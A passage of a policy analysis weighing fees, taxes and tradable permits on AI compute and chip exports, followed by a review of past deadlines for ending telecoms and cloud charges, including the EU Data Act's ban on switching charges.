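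Egan and Heim propose the checks but not a particular charge, so a provider would have to decide how to recover the cost. Suppose a check costs $500 and 200 of a provider's 100,000 customers are above the threshold. The provider could charge each of those 200 customers $500 or add $1 to every customer's bill. The first option would make it more expensive to use several providers in parallel, because a customer with three providers would pay for three checks. A shared register of checked customers would avoid repeat checks and make it easier to notice a customer who splits a large training run among several clouds.

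### Taxes on compute and tokens

A compute tax would charge for each operation, or for each hour on a chip. An Nvidia H100 working at 40% of its peak speed performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour. A tax of $1 per 10^18 operations would add about $1.40 to the price of an H100-hour, and the tax on a training run of 10^26 operations would be $100 million.

Such a tax may not make AI safer. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), by Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager, models competing developers who divide their spending between performance and safety, where the level of safety affects the chance of a disaster. When the developers are alike, more expensive compute improves safety only if performance grows faster with spending than safety does. Otherwise the tax reduces safety more than it reduces performance. The result is theoretical, and nobody has measured the two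 growth rates well enough to know which case applies. The model suggests that exempting computing for safety research could be an inexpensive way to improve the tax, if officials can tell it apart from other research.

Two proposals to tax AI use are mainly about raising revenue rather than safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested a "token tax" in an interview with Axios in May 2025. Each time a customer pays to use a model, perhaps 3% of the revenue would go to the government for redistribution. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood discuss taxes on tokens and compute as possible sources of revenue if AI reduces what people earn from work.

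The company in the first section's example spends $8,000 a month on tokens, so a 3% tax would cost it up to $240. A fixed tax of $1 per million output tokens would instead add 2.5% to the output price of GPT-6.2 Astra ($40) but 10% to that of the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol ($10). This would give customers a reason to prefer the stronger model, the opposite of what a safety regulator would want.

A token tax on sales also misses models that a developer uses only internally. If the developer's most capable system only writes code for the company's own engineers, there are no sales to tax, but a tax on compute would still apply.

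### Tradable permits

Under a permit system, the regulator fixes the total amount of computing power and lets companies trade the right to use it. Marco Bornstein and Amrit Singh Bedi propose one in *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026). A company that needs less than its allowance could sell the rest to one that needs more. They aim to cut emissions and reward efficiency, which they expect to help universities and small companies.

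The same design could limit computing for safety reasons, but a regulator worried about individual models would also need to limit the size of each training run. If it only issued permits for a total of 100 million GPU-hours, one company could buy them all and use them for a single enormous run. The cap on total use would not make that run any less dangerous. The limit on each run would have to apply no matter how many permits a company bought.

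The United States came close to a system of national quotas. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule limiting how much AI computing power companies could export to most countries. It allocated many of them the equivalent of roughly 50,000 advanced chips each, and countries could not trade their allocations. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May, before companies had to comply with it.

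### When does a fee work better than a cap?

The standard analysis of whether to use a fee or a cap is the economist Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). If a regulator knew exactly how much computing companies would buy at each price, either could produce the same result. In practice the regulator has to guess. If it guesses wrong, a fee leads companies to buy more or less computing than it intended, while a cap leads to a higher or lower price than it expected.

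Suppose a regulator wants to limit large training runs to 100 million GPU-hours a month. It believes companies would use 150 million with no fee, and each dollar charged per GPU-hour would reduce this by 25 million. A fee of $2 per GPU-hour should then achieve the target. Issuing 100 million one-hour permits a month should also achieve it, and the permits would trade at $2 each.

Demand turns out to be higher than expected, and companies would use 200 million GPU-hours with no fee. With the $2 fee, they use 150 million, which is 50% above the target and the same amount the regulator had expected if it did nothing. With permits, use stays at 100 million, but companies bid the price up to $4.

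Which mistake is worse depends on how quickly the harm from each additional GPU-hour grows as use rises. In both cases below, the 100-millionth GPU-hour causes $2 of harm. For every extra million GPU-hours used, the harm from each additional one rises by one cent in the first case and 16 cents in the second.

| | $2 fee | 100 million permits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual use | 150 million GPU-hours | 100 million GPU-hours |
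| Price of the right to use one GPU-hour | $2 | $4 |
| Monthly loss if harm rises slowly (best use is 140 million) | $2.5 million | $40 million |
| Monthly loss if harm rises steeply (best use is 110 million) | $160 million | $10 million |

Losses are measured against the best amount of computing, given the true demand. When harm rises slowly, the permits block 40 million GPU-hours that would have been worth more than the harm they would have caused. When harm rises steeply, the fee allows 40 million GPU-hours that cause more harm than they are worth.

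Weitzman's formula gives the average advantage of a fee over a cap. In the terms of this example, it is:

advantage = σ² (d − h) / (2d²)

Here σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about what companies will pay, d is how steeply their willingness to pay falls as use increases, and h is how steeply the harm rises. The fee is better than the cap if d is larger than h, and worse if d is smaller. In the example, d is four cents per million GPU-hours, which lies between the two values of h. A larger variance makes the choice between fee and cap matter more, but doesn't change which is better.

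For AI, whether a fee or a limit is better depends on the danger. Small frauds committed with AI might increase roughly in line with use, which favours a fee. If a model becomes able to help build a biological weapon once training passes some size, the harm rises steeply at that size, so a limit is safer. If a fee is too low, a regulator can correct it the following month, but by then a company may have trained the model and copied its weights.

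A regulator can also combine a fee with a cap. Marc Roberts and Michael Spence showed in 1976 how permits and a fee could work together when costs are uncertain. If the regulator in the example sold extra permits to anyone who would pay $3, companies would use 125 million GPU-hours, which is between the amounts under the fee alone and the cap alone. The American chip rules similarly combine the 25% duty with a limit on exports of a chip to China, set at half the volume sold to US customers. CNAS estimated that this limit would allow about 900,000 H200s.

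### Would charges protect the richest companies?

Charges, especially flat fees, can hold back small users more than the largest developers. A $1 million licence fee is 10% of the budget of a company that spends $10 million, but only 0.01% for one that spends $10 billion.

The usual proposal is to exempt small users from the charge, as Sastry and colleagues recommend for compute rules in general. Suppose the first 100,000 GPU-hours a year are free and each additional hour costs $2. A university group that uses 50,000 hours pays nothing, a start-up that uses 200,000 pays $200,000, and a developer that uses 50 million pays $99.8 million. The developer could try to avoid the fee by dividing its work equally among 500 subsidiaries, so the exemption requires reliable checks on who owns each customer.

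Permits also create a problem if the regulator gives them away according to past use. At $4 each, 50 million free permits would give a company an asset worth $200 million, while a new competitor would have to buy its own. The company could also block that competitor by refusing to sell its spare permits. An auction that limits how many permits each company can buy would prevent most of these problems. The objection is therefore a good reason to reject flat fees and free permits, but a weaker reason to reject a fee with an exemption.

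### Would the work move abroad?

Dong notes that Chinese companies can use restricted chips without breaking export controls by renting GPUs from clouds outside China, and that ByteDance trained models on Oracle's cloud in the United States. If a country taxed GPU-hours in its own data centres, companies could similarly move their training runs abroad, and the country would lose their business.

Governments and chipmakers can extend restrictions to computing work that moves abroad, though this has drawbacks. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* that Nvidia told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. Since mid-November 2026, the US government has also tightened controls on foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely, according to BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing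 Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026).

A tax on chips would be harder to avoid than a tax on each hour of use, because so few companies make advanced chips. A tax of $10,000 on a GPU that customers rent for 70% of the time over four years adds about $0.41 to the cost of each rented hour, wherever the owner installs it. But a hospital would pay the same rate as a company training the largest models, whereas an hourly tax can set different rates for them.

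### Does the state gain an interest in selling what it restricts?

Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, objected to the 15% deal, saying export controls "aren't bargaining chips". A government that profits from each sale has a reason to approve sales it should refuse. If customs valued H200s at $30,000 each, the charge on the 580,000 approved chips would raise about $4.4 billion. BIS, which decides whether the sales are safe, had a budget of about $190 million in 2024.

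Some details of the chip deal are consistent with this worry. The approved buyers include Alibaba and Tencent, which the US defence department lists as Chinese military companies. Meeks adds that the administration asked Nvidia to donate to the White House ballroom and that Nvidia did so shortly before it got permission to sell H200s (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Meeks Issues Statement on Transcribed Interview with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*, 2026). He also accuses officials of failing to vet the licence applications carefully.

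The money may not have decided the matter. Nvidia had lobbied for months, and the administration argued that the sales would strengthen the American technology industry. Washington also tightened its controls in November 2026 although it stood to lose revenue. Revenue is still an incentive, and a legislature can reduce it by limiting fees to the cost of supervision or by forbidding officials to consider revenue in licensing decisions. A ban on considering revenue would be hard to enforce against a president who negotiates the rate himself. A cost limit is easier to check, but it rules out a fee high enough to discourage computing.

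### What if capability grows without more compute?

Any charge on compute assumes that more capable models need more of it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave reasons to doubt this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He wrote that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10^26 operations in training. Outside estimates of their compute were typically too high.

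California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest AI developers, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. A licence fee that began at that size would have missed most of the year's Claude models. Regulators could lower the threshold to 10^25, which the EU's AI Act already uses for its stricter duties, but models would again fall below it as algorithms improved.

A tax with no threshold would also weaken over time. Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given model by two-thirds each year. At $1 per 10^18 operations, the tax on a model would fall from $100 million to about $11 million in two years. To keep the tax at $100 million, the regulator would have to multiply the rate by nine, and everyone else who rents a GPU would pay that rate too. A high tax would also give developers another reason to look for efficient algorithms, which smaller and less careful developers could later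 copy.

Compute still matters because developers need it to find better algorithms. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is a reason to charge for a company's total use, including its experiments, and not only for the final training run. Basing a licence on what a model can do, with a fee that pays for the tests, would be more direct. But a regulator can test capabilities only once a model exists, whereas it can measure compute before training starts.

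## Have deadlines for ending access charges been kept?

The EU ended mobile roaming surcharges on the day its law had set, and US phone companies kept to their schedule and stopped charging each other for completing most calls. Deadlines for technical work have been kept less often. US mobile carriers were more than four years late in letting customers keep their numbers when they switched carriers, euro-area banks needed an extra six months to change their payment systems, and the EU has postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems by a year or more.

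The Data Act bans switching charges from 12 January 2027 and sets deadlines for technical work that providers must do to help customers move. A proposal now before the EU's legislators would relax the technical duties for some older contracts but would not change the date of the ban.

The dates below come from the EU's regulations on roaming, payments and AI, and from orders of the FCC, the US telecoms regulator.

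| Rule | Kind | Original deadline | Final date | Form of change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of EU roaming surcharges | Phase-out of a charge | 15 June 2017 | 15 June 2017 | None after the law passed | – |
| End of US call completion charges, larger carriers | Phase-out of a charge | 1 July 2017 | 1 July 2017 | None to the main schedule | – |
| The same, smaller rural carriers | Phase-out of a charge | 1 July 2020 | 1 July 2020 | None to the main schedule | – |
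| US wireless number portability | Technical duty | 30 June 1999 | 24 November 2003 | Three extensions by the regulator | Unfinished technology, then the cost of building networks, then time to prepare |
| Euro payments migration | Technical duty | 1 February 2014 | 1 August 2014 | Grace period, adopted after the deadline | Too few payments had moved to the new formats |
| AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | Compliance duty | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | Amending law | Late technical standards |
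| AI Act, high-risk systems inside products | Compliance duty | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | Amending law | Late technical standards |

Five hand-picked cases are too few and too selective to show how often such deadlines are kept. They are famous or well documented, so failures that drew little attention may be missing. Even if the two phase-outs were a random sample, two successes out of two would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 22%, because an event with that probability happens twice in a row about 5% of the time. The cases are more useful for showing what leads to a deadline being kept or missed.

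### Roaming surcharges

When a customer uses a phone abroad, the foreign network charges the customer's home operator a wholesale price, and the home operator charges the customer a retail price. Few people choose an operator for its prices abroad, so competition did little to lower them. In 2007 the EU capped both prices. Four large operators challenged the law, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld it in 2010.

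The retail cap fell nearly every year. For a call made in another EU country, the maximum price before tax was:

| From | Maximum price per minute |
|---|---|
| 2007 | €0.49 |
| 2009 | €0.43 |
| 2011 | €0.35 |
| 2012 | €0.29 |
| 2014 | €0.19 |
| 30 April 2016 | Home price plus at most €0.05 |
| 15 June 2017 | Home price |

For the first eight years, the law set no date for ending the roaming surcharge. The 2007 regulation was temporary and would have expired in June 2010, but legislators extended it in 2009 and replaced it in 2012. In 2010 the European Commission set a political target of bringing the gap between roaming and home prices close to zero by 2015. In April 2014 the European Parliament voted to end the surcharge on 15 December 2015. National governments wanted to start with a limited allowance and review the matter in 2018. The two sides settled on 15 June 2017 and wrote that date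 into a regulation in November 2015.

Whether the EU was on time therefore depends on which date is used. It met the date in the law exactly, but that date was 18 months later than the one Parliament had voted for. Much of the delay in ending a charge can happen before any deadline becomes binding, and this delay doesn't show up when only legal dates are compared.

The 2015 regulation also made the ban conditional on a second law to cut wholesale prices. The wholesale cap on data was then €0.05 per megabyte, or €50 per gigabyte. An operator that sold 5 GB for €20 a month could have owed a foreign network up to €250 if the customer used it all on holiday. The second law lowered the cap to €7.70 per gigabyte, so the operator would owe at most €38.50. The EU published that law on 9 June 2017, six days before the deadline. If the negotiations had taken a few weeks longer, the ban would have started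 late even though its date was fixed.

Since €38.50 was still more than the customer paid, the EU let operators limit free roaming. For an unlimited plan, the operator must allow at least twice the volume that the monthly price would buy at the wholesale cap:

minimum allowance = 2 × monthly price before tax / wholesale cap

A customer paying €20 got at least 5.2 GB of roaming data in 2017. The wholesale cap has since fallen to €1.10 per GB, so the same plan now includes at least 36 GB. Operators can charge for data above the allowance and add a surcharge for customers who live mostly abroad. A national regulator can let an operator keep its surcharges if losses on roaming reach 3% of its margin on mobile services. Regulators in Finland, Estonia and Lithuania, among others, used this power.

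The roaming law covered only people travelling. Operators could charge what they liked when a customer at home in Germany called a number in France, until the EU capped the price of such calls in 2019. The Data Act creates a similar gap by treating switching and parallel use separately.

The EU's ban on roaming charges stopped applying in Britain at the end of 2020. EE, Vodafone and Three brought back charges for many customers in 2022, while O2 did not. Three had introduced free roaming in several countries in 2013, four years before the EU required it, but that early concession did not last once the legal duty had gone. EU legislators renewed the ban in 2022 for another ten years.

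### Charges between American phone companies

American phone companies used to charge each other by the minute for completing calls, at rates that depended on where the call came from. These charges were much like the mobile termination rates discussed earlier. In 2001 the FCC proposed abolishing them, but it did not order this until November 2011. It chose "bill and keep", in which each company recovers its costs from its own customers and charges other phone companies nothing.

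The FCC lowered the rates every July. In 2012 and 2013, companies had to cut their charges for in-state calls to match those for interstate calls, which were usually lower. Larger companies then cut their rates in three equal steps to $0.0007 a minute by 2016, and to zero in 2017. Smaller rural companies, which depended more on the revenue, had until 2020. Carriers and state regulators challenged the order in court, and a federal appeals court upheld it in 2014.

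The FCC postponed one part of the reform, the only one that cut charges straight to zero. It had wanted landline and mobile companies to stop charging each other for local calls in December 2011, but before that date it gave companies with existing agreements until July 2012 to adjust.

The FCC openly planned for a waterbed effect, in which cutting one charge pushes up another. It let companies recover part of the lost revenue through a new monthly charge on their own customers. For households served by larger companies, this charge could rise by up to $0.50 a year to a maximum of $2.50. This softened the companies' opposition, but customers paid for some of the reform. The Data Act has no such mechanism because cloud providers are already free to raise their ordinary prices.

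The schedule also left out some charges. It ended payments for completing a call, but companies could still charge long-distance carriers for starting one. The FCC capped those charges in 2011 without setting an end date. In 2020 it decided to phase out many of them for toll-free calls by July 2023.

### Number portability

Number portability resembles the Data Act's technical duties more than its ban on fees. Without it, a customer who changes phone company has to tell everyone a new number, which discourages switching even if leaving costs nothing. In July 1996 the FCC ordered mobile carriers in the largest American cities to start letting departing customers keep their numbers by 30 June 1999.

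Making phone numbers portable took substantial work. Networks had always used the phone number to identify the customer's carrier. With portability, the caller's network instead looks up the number in a shared database, which returns a code for the customer's current carrier. Mobile networks had also used the number to recognise phones visiting from other areas, so carriers had to give each phone a separate identifier and update their systems to handle it.

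The FCC extended the deadline three times:

- In September 1998 one of its bureaus moved the date to 31 March 2000, because the industry needed more time to develop the technology.
- In February 1999 the full commission moved it to 24 November 2002. It reasoned that competition between mobile carriers was already growing and that new entrants should spend their money on building networks first.
- In July 2002 it refused Verizon Wireless's request for a permanent exemption but allowed one more year. Carriers were also adapting to a new system for sharing out blocks of numbers, and the FCC wanted to give them time to prepare for portability.

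The reasons given for the delay changed from technology to cost and then to workload, which suggests that technical obstacles explain only part of it. Mobile customers in Britain and Hong Kong could keep their numbers from 1999, and American landline companies had introduced portability in the largest cities by the end of 1998. US mobile networks had complications of their own, but it is hard to attribute another four years to those complications alone.

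The carriers had a commercial reason to wait, since portability would make it easier for their customers to leave. Each extension made the next one more plausible. A carrier would have gained little by spending heavily to be ready for the 1999 deadline, and it saved money by doing nothing.

The last deadline was kept, after a federal appeals court rejected the carriers' challenge in June 2003. Later that month Verizon Wireless, the largest carrier, dropped its opposition and promised to make portability work. Portability began on 24 November 2003 in the 100 largest metropolitan areas and reached most other places by May 2004. Several carriers had meanwhile added a monthly fee to customers' bills to cover the cost of introducing it, so customers who never switched also paid.

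### Euro payments and the AI Act

Europe's banks first tried to introduce common formats for bank transfers and direct debits without a legal deadline. Their industry body aimed for wide use by the end of 2010, but many companies saw no reason to abandon national systems that worked. In 2012 the EU passed a regulation requiring the change by 1 February 2014.

By November 2013, about 64% of transfers in the euro area used the new format, but only 26% of direct debits did. Strictly enforcing the deadline would have forced banks to refuse payments still in the old formats, including some wages and rent. In January 2014, the Commission proposed a grace period that would let banks process the old formats until 1 August. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, signed the change on 26 February, after the deadline had passed, and backdated it to 31 January. The EU can therefore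 relax a deadline retroactively when enforcing it would cause serious disruption.

The AI Act's high-risk rules cover systems used in areas such as hiring and law enforcement, and systems built into products such as medical devices. The rules depend on technical standards that describe, for example, how a company should test a system. The European Commission's *Digital Package*, a set of questions and answers on its November 2025 proposals, explains that these standards were late. The Commission proposed applying the rules once it had confirmed that enough standards and guidance were available, with a maximum delay of 16 months for stand-alone systems and 12 months for products.

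The Council preferred fixed dates, and its March 2026 position already contained the deadlines of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to CADE's *EU Council agrees position to simplify implementation of AI rules*. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reports that negotiators reached a deal on 6 May, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council gave its final approval at the end of June. The delay took effect in July, weeks before the first old deadline. Companies that had prepared for August 2026 had borne the cost of meeting the deadline, while those that had waited got 16 more months. As with number portability, that gives companies a reason to doubt the new dates.

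### Does the Digital Omnibus move the Data Act's date?

The proposal that delayed the AI Act was part of a larger package called the Digital Omnibus. The Commission published it on 19 November 2025, two months after most of the Data Act began to apply. The part that covers the Data Act is still under negotiation. It would exempt two groups of contracts from most of the switching duties if the parties signed them on or before 12 September 2025:

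- contracts for services that the provider has adapted mostly to one customer's needs
- contracts with providers that have fewer than about 750 employees.

Neither exemption covers basic infrastructure, so a customer that rents GPUs would keep all its rights. The Commission expects the exemptions to save providers about €1.5 billion in total by sparing them from renegotiating old contracts. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), a technology industry association, asked legislators to go further and exclude all online software and development platforms from the switching rules, whatever the size of the provider or the date of the contract.

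Governments had expected to settle their position in June 2026, but a group led by Germany asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus*, an article by the Czech industry association AAVIT. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreement on 21 October. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The German government's main criticism concerned the protection of trade secrets, not the end of switching charges, according to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026).

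The Council's position is only a negotiating mandate, so it does not change the law or move the date. The governments also seem to want the ban to survive. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft of the mandate from 22 June, keeps Article 29 in force for both groups of exempted contracts. Any term in those contracts that breaks the ban or the cost cap would be void. The draft's recitals describe switching charges as "a serious obstacle to switching" and state that the lighter rules should not undermine the withdrawal of these charges. Ireland's presidency revised the Data Act provisions again before the October agreement, so the scope of the exemptions may have changed, but a reversal on the ban would have been a sharp break with both the Commission's proposal and the June draft.

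The June draft would nevertheless weaken the ban in practice. The Data Act defines a switching charge as a fee for work that the Act requires. If an exempted provider no longer has to help its customer move, it could argue that any help it gives is an optional service it can charge for. A court would probably still make the data transfer free, because the recitals refer separately to egress fees. But the provider might be able to charge for almost everything else, or refuse to do it.

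The exemptions would also remove the cost limit on charges for parallel use. The customer in the earlier example, which copies 10,000 GB a month to a rival, could then pay $900 a month instead of $200, at a list price of $0.09 per GB.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig says in *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* that it is unclear whether the fee disclosure duties in Article 29 would still be enforceable for the older contracts. This uncertainty should matter less than the loss of the cost limit, because providers must make most of these disclosures before the customer signs, and these customers have already signed.

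Early termination penalties could have the largest effect on a customer's bill. The Council's draft expressly allows every provider to include "proportionate" penalties in fixed-term contracts. The Data Act already mentions such penalties in its recitals, but an article would give providers a firmer legal basis. In the earlier example of a firm moving 100 TB, the penalty was $20,000, while the ban saved the firm $3,500 compared with the cost cap. Under the draft's recitals, penalties must not be an obstacle to switching. A regulator could challenge a high penalty on that ground, although any penalty discourages switching to some extent.

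Greenberg Traurig also points out that neither the Commission nor the Council has settled whether a customer may end any fixed-term contract early or may only demand that the provider transfer its data. If the customer may only demand a transfer, it could move its data for free in 2027 and still owe the ordinary service fee until the contract expires.

### Could Parliament change anything in time?

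Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027, after the ban has started. It will then have to negotiate with the Council and the Commission. The AI part of the package entered into force about four months after the Council adopted its position. At the same speed, the Data Act changes would take effect in June 2027, five months after the start of the ban.

In practice, the process will probably be slower. Legislators hurried with the AI Act because its rules would otherwise have applied in August 2026, and no similar deadline is forcing them to finish the data package. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) described the camps in Parliament as still far apart in October, and much of the dispute concerns personal data and AI training rather than cloud fees. In March 2026 the EU's heads of government called for agreement on all pending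 simplification packages by the end of the year, a target the data package will miss.

Parliament is also unlikely to try to keep the charges. In a draft opinion, the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee (2026) warned that broad exemptions could weaken portability and fragment the switching rules. *Regulating Data* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Simmons & Simmons, reports that this committee and the internal market committee both propose deleting the two exemptions. The committees fear that providers would relabel standard products as custom-made and that customers with old contracts would remain locked in for years. For example, a small software company that signed a five-year contract in June 2025 could rely on its exemption until June 2030.

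These are draft opinions, and the two committees leading the work have not taken the same position. Whether the full Parliament accepts the exemptions, rejects them or trades them for something else, its decision would affect the technical duties, penalties and parallel use more than the date of the ban.

The EU could in theory postpone the ban on switching charges retroactively, as it did with the euro payments deadline in 2014. But enforcing that deadline could have stopped people's wages from being paid, and the Commission proposed the postponement before the deadline passed. Nobody with a formal role in the current negotiations appears to have proposed a similar extension.

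Until the package becomes law, small providers have to follow the existing rules in full. Those that have already renegotiated their contracts can't recover the cost, so the €1.5 billion saving shrinks with each month of delay. Providers that have held off because they expect an exemption are breaking rules that have applied since September 2025. They are counting on the law changing in their favour, as it did for companies that were unprepared for the AI Act.

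### Why do some dates hold?

Four features might explain why the roaming and call completion deadlines held and the others did not.

| Case | Binding date | Price fell in steps | Ready for the original date | Large firms moved early | Original date kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roaming | Yes | Yes | Yes, after wholesale prices fell | Some | Yes |
| Call completion | Yes | Yes | Yes | They supported low rates | Yes |
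| Number portability | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Euro payments | Yes | No | No | Many banks | No |
| AI Act | Yes | No | No | Unclear | No |

Fixing a deadline in law seems to help, although it cannot explain why the five deadlines had different results, since all five were binding. Europe's banks missed their voluntary target by years but were only six months late under the regulation, and British roaming charges returned after the legal ban lapsed. How hard the date is to change seems to matter less. An FCC bureau could grant the first extension for number portability by itself. Postponing the AI Act needed the agreement of Parliament and the Council, but they still did it in about eight months.

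Both phase-outs lowered the price in stages, and none of the technical duties did. Gradual cuts give companies time to find other revenue and leave less to fight over at the end. By April 2016 the roaming surcharge was at most €0.05 a minute, so few operators had much reason to lobby to keep it. The FCC postponed its one immediate cut to zero, which also supports this explanation. But a price can fall by a third each year, while a database either works or doesn't. Because only the charges were cut in stages, the apparent benefit of stages may just reflect that charges are easier to end.

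**Technical readiness** fits the table at least as well. Ending a charge mainly requires a company to change its bills, while the missed deadlines all depended on new systems or standards. But readiness partly depends on whether companies believe the deadline will be enforced. American mobile carriers were not ready in 1999, 2000 or 2002, but they were ready in 2003, after the regulator and the courts had refused to excuse them. If a regulator extends a deadline whenever an industry is unprepared, companies have less reason to prepare. For the AI Act, this criticism applies more to the standards bodies than to the companies, which could do little about the standards bodies' delay.

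**Early compliance by large firms.** Of the possible reasons why deadlines are kept, this one has the weakest evidence. Many large banks were ready for the new payment formats in 2014, but the deadline slipped because their business customers were not. Verizon Wireless changed its position only after the courts had ruled out its main way of avoiding the requirement. Some roaming and cloud companies cut charges early, but they may have done so because they expected a ban. Early compliance would then show that a deadline was already credible rather than make it credible. Three's return to roaming charges in Britain fits that view.

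The Data Act's ban on switching charges has all four features to some degree. A regulation sets its date. A cap limiting charges to cost comes before the ban, though this is a single step rather than a series of cuts. Providers need little new technology to stop charging, and the three largest already waive egress fees for many departing customers. The most convincing reason to expect the ban on time is that legislators have no realistic way to pass an amendment in the five weeks before 12 January.

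The technical duties look more like the cases where deadlines slipped, because some of these duties depend on common standards, as the AI Act's high-risk rules do. The Digital Omnibus would relax the technical duties for older contracts, but the charges would still end.

### Kept dates and weak rules

A government can meet a deadline and still leave many people paying. The roaming ban began on time, but with exceptions for heavy users, long stays and loss-making operators. The FCC ended charges for completing calls on time but left many charges for starting them. In both cases the main charge ended, and regulators later narrowed the exceptions. Free roaming allowances have grown as wholesale caps have fallen, and the FCC eventually dealt with toll-free calls.

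The Data Act's exceptions could be more important because they are larger than the charge it abolishes. The roaming surcharge was the main reason using a phone abroad was expensive, while egress fees are only a small part of the cost of leaving a cloud provider. Even perfect compliance from 12 January could therefore lead relatively few customers to change their behaviour.

Enforcement has already fallen behind. Germany's implementing law, which makes its telecoms and energy regulator responsible for enforcement, took effect on 30 May 2026, more than eight months after the deadline for member states to report their penalty rules. The October edition of Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* still reported that few countries had an operational Data Act authority. A customer in a country without one will have the same right to leave for free in January 2027, but may have to go to court over a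 few thousand euros if its provider charges it anyway.
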